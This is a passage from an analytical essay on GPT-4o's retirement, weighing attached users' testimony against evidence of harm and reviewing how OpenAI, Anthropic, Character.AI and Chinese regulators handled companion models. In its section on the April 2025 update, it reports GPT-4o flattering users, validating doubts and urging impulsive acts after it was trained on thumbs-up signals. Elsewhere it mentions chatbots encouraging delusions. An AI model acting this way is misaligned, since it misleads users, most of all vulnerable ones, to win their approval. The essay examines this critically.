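Fang and colleagues reported seeing no extreme use, but they did not report whether any of the 981 people who finished the trial attempted suicide or became psychotic. Even if none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. By the statistical rule of three, if an event happens to none of n people, its true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

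To see why, suppose each person has a chance p of the event. The chance that all n people escape it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3 ÷ n. For 981 people that is about 0.003, or one person in 327. Among ten million similar users, a rate that high would mean about 30,000 people in a month.

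A rate of one in 1,000 would be even easier to miss, because the trial would have a 37% chance of containing no cases. To lower the limit to one in 50,000, researchers would need about 150,000 people without a single event. A group that large would almost certainly include some events, because people also attempt suicide and become psychotic without using chatbots. Researchers would then have to compare the group's rate with that of similar people who used a different model or none.

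The rule of three also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will use the product. That is doubtful here.

### Who and what the trials leave out

The OpenAI and MIT studies both excluded people under 18 and covered only English conversations with participants in the United States. Fang and colleagues also removed anyone who missed the daily task for three days in a row. This makes sense for studying regular use, but a person whose mental health collapses in the second week may well stop doing the task and so be left out of the results.

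These studies are also limited by the models they tested. Fang and colleagues' trial ended before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so it can't show whether the updated version, which many users loved and which many accounts of delusions concern, was harmful. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading ones. Their finding that people tire of an effusive companion may well hold for newer models, because it depends partly on how people react. But a finding that one model recognizes a crisis has to be checked again with each new model.

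Companies or developers were also involved in much of this work. Fang and colleagues' trial had 11 authors, four of whom worked for OpenAI, which also provided the accounts. It is somewhat reassuring that the researchers registered their questions in advance and published the unwelcome link between heavy use and loneliness. But outsiders can't repeat Phang and colleagues' search of private conversations. The teams that tested Therabot, Ash and the empathy of GPT models were assessing their own products or using their own tools, whereas Kirk and colleagues had no chatbot to promote.

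Researchers have begun to study people at greater risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves, received emergency care or had another mental health problem. The survey covers why they turned to AI and how they judge its benefits and harms. It reaches people most trials miss, but it relies on their memories, has no comparison group, and can't include anyone who died.

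## Does emotional dependence discredit what users say?

Participants in the trials mostly talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so most of what we know about people who are deeply attached to a model comes from those people themselves. There is a quick argument for discounting what they say:

1. These users are emotionally attached to the model.
2. Attachment distorts people's judgement of whether something is good for them.
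3. Their testimony that the model helps them therefore counts for little.

The first step is true of many campaigners, but not all. Researchers found attachment in about 15% to 78% of posts, depending on the language and the definition. The 78% figure may be too high, because Naito put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone. Other people wanted GPT-4o for their work or thought GPT-5 performed worse. A developer that applied the argument to everyone who objected would dismiss many people who were never attached.

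The second step is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it from AI users. A small piece comes from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), in which users of AI companions imagined one of two updates. One group imagined an update that improved the companion's grasp of language. The other imagined one that let the companion talk to thousands more people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them. Both groups agreed that the companion had become technically more capable, but the second group agreed less strongly (77 out of 100, compared with 83). The second group may just have thought better language was the bigger improvement. If jealousy did affect their technical judgement, as the researchers suggest, it didn't stop them from recognising that the companion had improved.

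Attachment probably distorts some claims more than others. The campaign's press release quotes a musician who lost the use of an arm in an accident and says that, through GPT-4o, "I write again". Affection for the model might lead the musician to give it too much credit, but it is unlikely to cause a mistake about writing again. Attached users also pay close attention. In September 2025 they noticed that some replies didn't sound like GPT-4o, and OpenAI then confirmed they were right.

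Even if the first two steps were true, the third wouldn't follow. Imagine 100 attached users whom a model helped and 100 whom it didn't. Attachment makes people generous, so 90 of the first group and 60 of the second say it helped. If one of these 150 people says the model helped, there is a 60% chance that it did, up from 50% before they spoke. Among less attached users, the numbers might be 80 and 20, and the same statement would raise the chance to 80%. Attachment makes the testimony much weaker in this example, but it would be worthless only if people were equally likely to praise the model whether or not it helped them. Nobody has measured these rates for GPT-4o.

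### What does distress show?

Campaigners point to users' distress as proof of how much GPT-4o helped them, while critics see the same distress as proof of unhealthy dependence. But people are upset to lose many different things:

| What someone loses | Soon afterwards | Months later, without a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing aid | Frustration and missed conversations | Still misses conversations |
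| An effective medicine | Returning symptoms, sometimes withdrawal | Often still ill |
| An addictive drug | Withdrawal and craving | Often healthier than before stopping |
| A friend | Grief | Less grief, but still without the friend |

All four people would be distressed in the first few weeks, and an observer couldn't tell from that who had lost something good, since people can grieve even for a friend who was a bad influence. Withdrawal symptoms don't settle the matter either, because people can have them after stopping an antidepressant that was helping. How the four are doing later is more informative, but it can also mislead, because most people eventually recover from losing even a friend who was good for them.

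De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users of Replika, a companion app, to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, the users expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as their favourite app. The researchers recruited these committed users through Replika's official channels, with help from its chief executive. The answers suggest that the bond is more like a relationship than brand loyalty, but relationships can be harmful.

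People may grieve even when an update improves their companion. In the experiment with imaginary updates, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion got better at language, and 40 when it fell in love with other users.

### What happened after Replika and Soulmate changed

Users have lost AI companions before. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted back now wrote "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

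De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the removal to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The balance didn't shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the uproar.

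The evidence of damage to mental health is weaker. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and found them in 4 posts before the change (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%). But of the 100 posts they read that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly described any, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Different people may also have been posting after the change. Many users were also complaining as customers. The word "refund" appeared in 321 posts after the change, about five times as many as the mental health phrases.

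De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts can't establish cause, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their companion. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but they could switch back to the old version. The researchers describe this as evidence that companies can harm users' mental health, but that claim goes well beyond what they measured, which was how much people expected to mourn in an imaginary situation.

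Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks (2024), who studies relationships between people and machines, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorically or literally. One, called Mike, told Banks "My heart is broken", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* A few users were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

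Most of the 58 coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, but the recreation may not fully replace what they lost. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had moved their companions questioned whether the companions were still the same.

How a relationship ends also seems to matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) concludes that ending access to a companion isn't inherently harmful and is often essential, but that a sudden ending without support can be traumatic. Users generally got more closure from endings they chose than from ones a company imposed, according to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's forum. But people who choose to leave may already have been losing interest, so a company can't assume that a farewell screen would give everyone else the same closure.

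This evidence supports the campaigners' claim that removing a model hurts people, at least for a while. It doesn't show whether the companions had been good for them. Neither study measured how users were doing before they met their companions, or followed them long enough to see who recovered.

### Is it unjust to discount attached users?

Critics of the discounting argument take much of their vocabulary from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Her *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, Dickie, and Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right. She knows enough to be suspicious because she loves Dickie, but that love also makes it easy to dismiss her as too upset to think clearly.

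Fricker defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In the central case, the prejudice is about the speaker's social identity, such as their race or sex. Fricker says hearers should match the credibility they give someone to the evidence that the person is telling the truth. A developer would break this rule if it believed office workers who said GPT-4o saved them an hour a day but doubted autistic people who said the same, just because they were autistic.

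In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, Kidd and Carel (2016) argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to this injustice because others see them as confused, overemotional or prone to exaggeration. They cite a 1984 study of 74 visits to the doctor, in which only 17 patients got to finish explaining why they had come. On average, the doctor first interrupted after 18 seconds. Kidd and Carel also point out that a stereotype can survive contrary evidence. If an ill person gives a clear and sensible account, a listener may decide that the person is just having a good day.

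*Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) describes a young man on a psychiatric ward who said he was related to the leader of the Soviet Union. Staff thought this was a delusion, but it was true.

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, reply that such stories don't establish how common the injustice is, or even that it occurred. Most people who say such a thing on a psychiatric ward probably are deluded, so the staff may have made an honest mistake, which Fricker doesn't count as testimonial injustice. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how often prejudice leads doctors to disbelieve patients. They add that doctors sometimes have good reason to set aside part of what a patient tells them, and that some illnesses make people less reliable. Kidd and Carel accept the last point, naming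 psychosis and dementia, and limit their argument to people with long-term physical illnesses. Applying it to a user in a mental health crisis needs further argument.

The #keep4o community's complaints about OpenAI include a list of mocking posts by employees, one of which invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. If the list is accurate, some employees treated upset customers with contempt. The posts don't show whether the company disbelieved those customers, or whether prejudice was the reason.

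But a developer can't defend the discounting argument just by showing that it isn't prejudiced, because ignoring useful evidence is a mistake even when it isn't an injustice. Under Fricker's rule, the campaigners would also be wrong to ask for more belief than the evidence supports.

### Could users have learned to want too little?

Testimony can also be open to doubt when users are honest and clear-headed, since people sometimes stop wanting things only because they can't have them. In a fable that Jon Elster (1983) discusses in *Sour Grapes*, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Although the fox no longer wants the grapes, it would have been better off with them, as the preface to a later edition points out.

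A lonely man might similarly say that he prefers GPT-4o to people. If he feels this way because he has given up on making friends, his satisfaction with the model doesn't show that he has what he needs. He might be much happier with three friends and no chatbot. Asking him won't settle whether his preferences have adjusted in this way, because he wouldn't have noticed the change.

The worry about adaptive preferences is serious, but it concerns what people want and how they value their lives. It doesn't apply to the factual claims many users make, such as that they finished a thesis. Elster also treats addiction separately from adaptive preferences, according to *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011).

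Colburn argues that adaptive preferences are a problem because the person can't be aware of what caused them. People can also adjust their wishes deliberately, which may make them more independent. For example, an autistic woman who finds parties exhausting might knowingly adapt to her limits by deciding to see two close friends a week and using GPT-4o to prepare for those visits.

Disabled people have long faced the assumption that they are only making the best of a bad life. Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, warns that such pervasive mistrust can itself be a serious injustice. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two main theories of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own quality of life. A developer would need a reason other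 than a user's diagnosis to think that the user's preference was adaptive.

The fable also applies to people who have lost the model. Some former users of GPT-4o may say that they never really needed it. That may be true, or they may be belittling what they can no longer have, as the fox did. OpenAI therefore can't treat their contentment as proof that the retirement didn't harm them.

### A prosthetic that can agree with you

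Campaigners answer the charge of dependence more directly by calling GPT-4o a "cognitive prosthetic" and rejecting the words "addiction" and "delusion". They see it as an accommodation, something that lets a disabled person do what others can do without it. People depend on wheelchairs every day, and nobody thinks a wheelchair user's distress at losing one is a symptom. The campaigners also say they use GPT-4o to engage better with other people, not to replace them.

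This is a good answer when the model helps with a specific task. If someone with a brain injury uses GPT-4o to turn a jumble of notes into a plan for the day, heavy use may just mean that they need a new plan every day.

But a sincere and accurate report of help can coexist with a harm that the person can't see. A man at the start of a manic episode might sleep three hours a night, draft plans for two businesses with the model's help, and say that he has never felt better. All of that may be true, and he may still be about to lose his savings. In the Human Line Project's accounts, relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight much more often than users did. The comparison with a wheelchair fails here because a wheelchair can't encourage a delusion, while a chatbot can do so in the same conversation in which it helps someone plan the day.

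People may also miss less dramatic harms. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* describes young adults who felt generally positive about their AI romantic companions but kept them largely secret from their real partners. It concludes that they often fail to see what this does to their relationships. But they may see it well enough, or they may keep the secret because they expect a partner to disapprove of something harmless. *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026), which studied 1,131 posts and surveyed 610 people, concludes that relationships with AI can both improve well-being and damage it.

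The possibility of unseen harm justifies checking some accounts more carefully, but not treating praise itself as a symptom. If reviewers took warm praise as proof of dependence and angry praise as proof of instability, no user could provide evidence that a model helped. Reviewers should look for other signs of trouble, such as a sudden drop in sleep, grand new plans, a break with old friends or a worried relative.

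### What would tell benefit from harm?

Suppose that Ana and Ben both say GPT-4o kept them going and that losing it was devastating. Their employers' records show how many days they worked each month:

| | Before GPT-4o | With GPT-4o | First month without it | Fifth month without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 15 | 9 | 6 | 14 |

Ana and Ben both worked least in the first month after losing the model, so a survey at that point would have made them look equally badly off. Over the longer period, Ana looks like someone who lost a hearing aid, and Ben looks like someone who gave up an addictive drug. A new medicine, a change of manager or something else could explain either pattern, but the records would give a reviewer good reason to believe Ana and to ask Ben more questions.

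Records like these are useful because the people who keep them have no stake in GPT-4o. An examiner who passes a thesis, for example, has no reason to favor the student's preferred chatbot. Clinic notes, school attendance records and unpaid bills can serve the same purpose if users agree to share them.

A break in access to a model is informative only if it lasts long enough for the initial shock to pass. The break in August 2025 was far too short, because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. The model has now been retired for almost ten months, since February 2026, so researchers could ask former users how they are doing and compare the answers with records from before the retirement. They would also have to ask what people have used since, because some rebuilt their companions through the API, much as Soulmate's users moved theirs elsewhere. Nobody should take a model away from a suicidal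 person to study the effects.

Testimony from former users is also useful, especially from those who drifted away from GPT-4o before the dispute began in August 2025, because they weren't campaigning to save it. If many of them say it got them through a bad year and they then stopped needing it, that is better evidence of benefit than similar testimony from people fighting to keep it. If many say they realized only afterwards how much of their lives it had taken up, current users' confidence that it helps them should count for less.

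Finally, researchers can use diaries or friends' accounts to check whether users see more or less of other people. If GPT-4o helps users engage with others, as the campaigners claim, they should have more contact with them. Less contact would be a warning sign, although someone who has just left an abusive partner may be better off for it. More contact isn't always good either, since people in a manic episode may phone everyone they know, so it is worth asking friends what the contact was like.

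## How do AI companies use what their users tell them?

AI companies learn about their users mainly from what people click, choose and write inside the product, and rarely from outside sources such as diaries, payslips or friends. Each way of collecting this in-product information favours a different kind of model.

| Channel | Who gets counted | What tends to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | People who bother to click | Replies that please straight away |
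| Comparison (A/B) tests | A small group of users, often for a short time | Versions that people use more or say they prefer |
| Complaints | People who are upset and expect an answer | Undoing sudden changes |
| Usage counts | Everyone who uses the product | Defaults and whatever is easiest to select |
| Interviews and surveys | People who agree to take part | Benefits and harms that people notice and will admit to |
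| Expert panels | People the company appoints | Precautions against risks that experts already know |

Ratings can reward flattery even if every user is honest. Suppose 100 people each ask a model about a plan, and 20 of the plans are bad. Users click thumbs-up 80% of the time when the model praises their plan, but only 30% of the time when it criticizes it. A model that praises the good plans and criticizes the bad ones gets 64 + 6 = 70 clicks. A model that praises every plan gets 80, and the extra ten come from misleading the people with bad plans, who most needed an honest reply.

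An A/B test is a randomized trial of two versions of a model, often with far more participants than an academic team could recruit. Its weakness is the outcome it measures, because clicks and time spent show which version people like this week but not which one will leave them better off in six months.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure in detail. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

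OpenAI trains such an update by having the model write replies, scoring them with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

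Before the release, most of the evidence was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery and had no release test for it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

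OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on favourable numbers or on a few people's unease. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The favourable A/B results also came from users' opinions, so this wasn't a case of testimony outperforming data. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, whereas users who clicked thumbs-up were judging whether a reply was pleasing. After the release, feedback from users also helped expose the problem their clicks had helped create.

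The episode weakens the case for treating users' affection as proof that a model is good for them, because people in the tests liked a version that OpenAI withdrew as unsafe within days. It equally weakens a company's case for dismissing users' accounts on the grounds that its own measurements look fine.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle changes. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model early, though those users would be self-selected.

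OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted by the later, longer account, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

In June 2025, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, promised in the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company would "hear directly from our users" about emotional impact. Two months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning.

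### Why OpenAI restored GPT-4o and then retired it

When Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back, he said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep older models, according to 量子位.

In its January 2026 notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It said it would concentrate on the models most people used, because these changes were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

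OpenAI changed its products in response to complaints, but it treated them as requests for a pleasant tone and a longer transition. It did not discuss people who said they used GPT-4o to manage a disability, and a warmth setting may do little for them.

The 0.1% figure shows that most users had moved on from GPT-4o or had never chosen it, and it helps a company work out the model's cost per person. But it is a poor measure of need.

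Campaigners pointed out that free users could not choose GPT-4o. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users and 5% of them pay, so 40 million can choose GPT-4o. If 800,000 do so on a given day, they make up 0.1% of all users but 2% of those who have the option.

A daily figure also misses people who use a model less often. If everyone who relied on GPT-4o opened it on two days a week, a daily count of 100,000 would represent 350,000 people.

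OpenAI also influenced the usage figure it used to decide, since it made newer models the default and its routing may have driven some people off GPT-4o. To tell these people apart from those who no longer wanted the model, OpenAI could have published the daily share of users choosing GPT-4o before and after routing began, and asked a sample of those who stopped using it why.

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who prefers GPT-4o's jokes and someone who can't plan a day without it. Drug policy often treats a small number of patients as a reason to help. US law, for example, offers companies incentives to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, because such drugs may not otherwise be profitable. GPT-4o's users may not have had a comparable need, but OpenAI couldn't rule one out by counting them.

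In its retirement notice, OpenAI did not give safety as a reason or mention emotional reliance, the lawsuits, or the clinicians who had preferred GPT-5's replies to GPT-4o's three months earlier. Safety may have played no part in the decision, or OpenAI may have left it out. Either way, nobody can fairly cite the notice as an official finding that GPT-4o was dangerous.

### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

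OpenAI introduced its measures of emotional reliance in October 2025 to distinguish healthy engagement from signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model and neglecting their relationships, well-being or obligations. Skipping work to talk to ChatGPT might be a problem by that definition, unlike saying good night to it.

OpenAI wrote guides describing good and bad replies to people who show such signs, had outside clinicians review them, and trained the model to follow them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader rated the updated GPT-5 97% compliant with the guides, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory replies of this kind in everyday use by about 80%. It also said it would test every future model for emotional reliance before release, which it had not done in April.

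These scores measure the model's replies, and users' lives may not improve when the scores do. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model answers that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them. One lonely person might phone a friend after reading that. Another might feel rejected and talk to a less careful chatbot, and the reply would still get full marks. OpenAI would have to follow up with users to find out which happens more often.

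The same tests weaken one possible defence of the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o, that its replacement handled these conversations better. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the version of GPT-5 that first replaced GPT-4o met OpenAI's later standard only 27% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's score on the automated test, so readers can't tell whether the replacement was an improvement.

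### The expert council

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside researchers to advise it on healthy interactions with AI. The council had eight members, from fields including psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (*OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*). OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) now lists six, without the original members from Stanford and Oxford. The council meets regularly and can question the company's plans, but OpenAI remains responsible for its own decisions. Before the announcement, members had helped OpenAI choose parental controls and word the alerts parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress.

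The council's best-known advice was about "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. In January 2026 the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent in unhealthy ways and that minors would get around the age checks.

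OpenAI twice delayed allowing erotic chats in ChatGPT, then shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to all three groups in its headline, so it is impossible to tell how much the council mattered. Android Authority reported that OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

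That order makes sense. But the public learned of the council's unanimous view from a newspaper. When an FDA advisory committee votes against a drug, anyone can read the transcript, which makes it harder for the agency to ignore the vote quietly. A private panel may speak more frankly, but outsiders can't tell whether the company listens. The council also consists of researchers and doctors, and nobody on OpenAI's list is there as someone who has relied on ChatGPT or been harmed by it.

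OpenAI has begun to consult people with "lived experience" in a limited way. In a partnership with the American Psychological Association, it plans to bring together teenagers, families and clinicians to inform its work. The company has also offered up to $2 million for independent studies. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* reports more than 1,000 applications, so many outside researchers are willing to do this work, but funding alone won't give them access to ChatGPT's logs.

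### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Most of OpenAI's 2026 changes concern people in crisis and teenagers. In May it introduced "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT consider worrying things a user said in an earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a related update improved safe replies by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not publish the starting rate, so safe replies could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

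OpenAI also asked whether users preferred ordinary replies written with or without the summaries, and found no meaningful difference. This is a better use of user preferences than in April 2025, because users are good judges of whether everyday chats have got worse, and OpenAI tested safety separately.

Another new feature, Trusted Contact, lets adult users name someone for OpenAI to notify if the user may need support. OpenAI developed it with clinicians, its council and the American Psychological Association. It could bring in a relative or friend who notices a problem the user can't see, but only if the user has chosen someone in advance.

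OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, and a separate teen version of ChatGPT followed on 18 August 2026. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful and keeps the harmful features for adults because they are profitable. The teen version does show that OpenAI can switch such behaviour off, but it doesn't prove that adults are being harmed, since regulators often restrict a product for children and allow it for adults.

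The rules may not be working as intended either. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Outside tests like this can reveal failures that a company missed, but not how many teenagers will run into them.

### Anthropic's studies and its retired models

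Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied emotional use in 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations from free and paid accounts. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which someone sought things like advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

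These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of users affected could be much larger. If every user had 35 conversations and one was about a personal problem, 2.9% of conversations would be affective, but every user would have had one. Anthropic also wrote that it had not examined extreme usage or cases where AI reinforces delusions, which matter most for vulnerable users.

Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported that some long counselling conversations turned into companionship even though the user hadn't come for that. A survey of why people started using Claude would miss this. Claude also pushed back in fewer than 10% of counselling and coaching conversations, and when it did, it was mostly to protect the user's well-being. On its own, the low rate could mean either that most requests were harmless or that Claude was too agreeable.

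Anthropic also uses Claude to interview people, through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. In March 2026, the company published what about 81,000 users had said they wanted from AI. Unlike a thumbs-up button, the tool can ask each participant follow-up questions. But the participants volunteered, and people may be more polite about Claude when Claude is interviewing them.

Supporters of GPT-4o often point to Anthropic as the company that treats old models properly, and 量子位 urged OpenAI to learn from it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. Anthropic says Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, is still available to all paying users and has a blog.

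The commitments are narrower than they may sound to someone who has lost a companion. Anthropic promised to store the weights, not to release them or keep the models running. Storage is also the fallback demand of the coalition seeking GPT-4o's weights. The retirement interviews are with the model, not its users, but in the pilot interview Claude Sonnet 3.6 generated a request for more support for people who valued a retiring model, and Anthropic published a trial support page.

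Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic chose it because it was interesting to study and "beloved by many users". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not promising the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number kept available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make more past models available again one day. Anthropic was more generous to its users than OpenAI, but it did not show that it had better evidence. It published no usage figures for this decision, no evidence that the model benefited anyone's health, and no assessment of emotional reliance among those who would keep using it.

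### Character.AI and China's companion apps

Character.AI did the opposite for users under 18. In October 2025 it announced that they would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, and that until then it would limit their chat time, starting at two hours a day. The company, which was already facing lawsuits from families, cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly.

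Character.AI ended the chats for teenagers as a precaution, before anyone had good evidence of how often they caused harm. The change must also have taken a source of comfort from some teenagers. The company could have learned a great deal by following a sample of them through the transition, because it knew the date in advance and the change applied to teenagers whether or not they were doing well.

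Chinese platforms removed companions more broadly on 15 July 2026, the day national rules on human-like AI services took effect. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) reports that at least two leading platforms removed companions that users had built. The rules forbid services from flattering users excessively or making them emotionally dependent at the expense of real relationships, and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. One platform let people move selected chats to a separate app, but a graduate student who had spent two years with a character someone else had created couldn't transfer anything.

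Users complained and some sued. 姜 noticed that they avoided the word "love" and insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property. If a rule makes dependence a reason to remove a companion, users have a strong reason not to mention their dependence. Companies and regulators who ask about attachment after announcing such a rule should expect less candid answers than before.

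### Who gains from which answer?

A company that earns money from subscriptions has a reason to encourage attachment, since people seldom cancel a service they think of as a friend. Anthropic has acknowledged that business incentives could lead developers to exploit users' emotions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to shaping replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The pledge is worth having, but OpenAI still decides which hours are beneficial, and that is hard to judge when a lonely user has long conversations with the model.

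The cost of running old models creates the opposite incentive. If 100,000 devoted users each pay $20 a month, they bring in $24 million a year, but a company that retires their favourite model loses only the subscriptions of those who leave. If one in ten cancels, the company loses $2.4 million a year, which may be less than it costs to keep the model running and test it for safety. The company then has a financial reason to believe that a newer model meets everyone's needs.

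Legal liability also mostly gives companies a reason to retire a model. A family can sue over a death, but someone who might have been comforted by a model that no longer exists has little basis for a lawsuit. Liability also affects what a company is willing to publish. If OpenAI published a careful study showing that GPT-4o harmed people, plaintiffs would quote it in court. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new protections, then discusses the lawsuits and asks readers to reserve judgement. In the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI said its response to the court included "difficult facts" about the boy's mental health and circumstances, and it filed the chat transcripts under seal. The family's lawyers may have selected passages that suit their case, as OpenAI complained, but OpenAI has the same reason to emphasize earlier illness.

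A critic can find a selfish motive for OpenAI whether it kept GPT-4o or retired it. Keeping the model would have brought in money from attached users, and retiring it cut costs and legal risk. A selfish motive is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind a decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

### Published reasons

The FDA publishes far more about the reasons for its decisions than AI companies do. Anyone can read why Unger and Woodcock disagreed about eteplirsen, and why Hamburg revoked bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o with a notice of fewer than 400 words that contained one figure about the model's use. The notice described no internal disagreement and gave no estimate of how many people would struggle without the model.

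Companies have some good reasons to publish less. Chat logs are private, competitors read what companies publish, and no law requires OpenAI to justify retiring a product. The FDA's published reasons can also be incomplete, since Woodcock's memo left out much of the pressure surrounding eteplirsen. But in its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI described the evidence on each side and admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts, with no obvious damage from publishing it. OpenAI wrote that account after a public embarrassment, about a mistake it had already reversed, and has published nothing comparable about a decision that its users still dispute.

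### What outside bodies require

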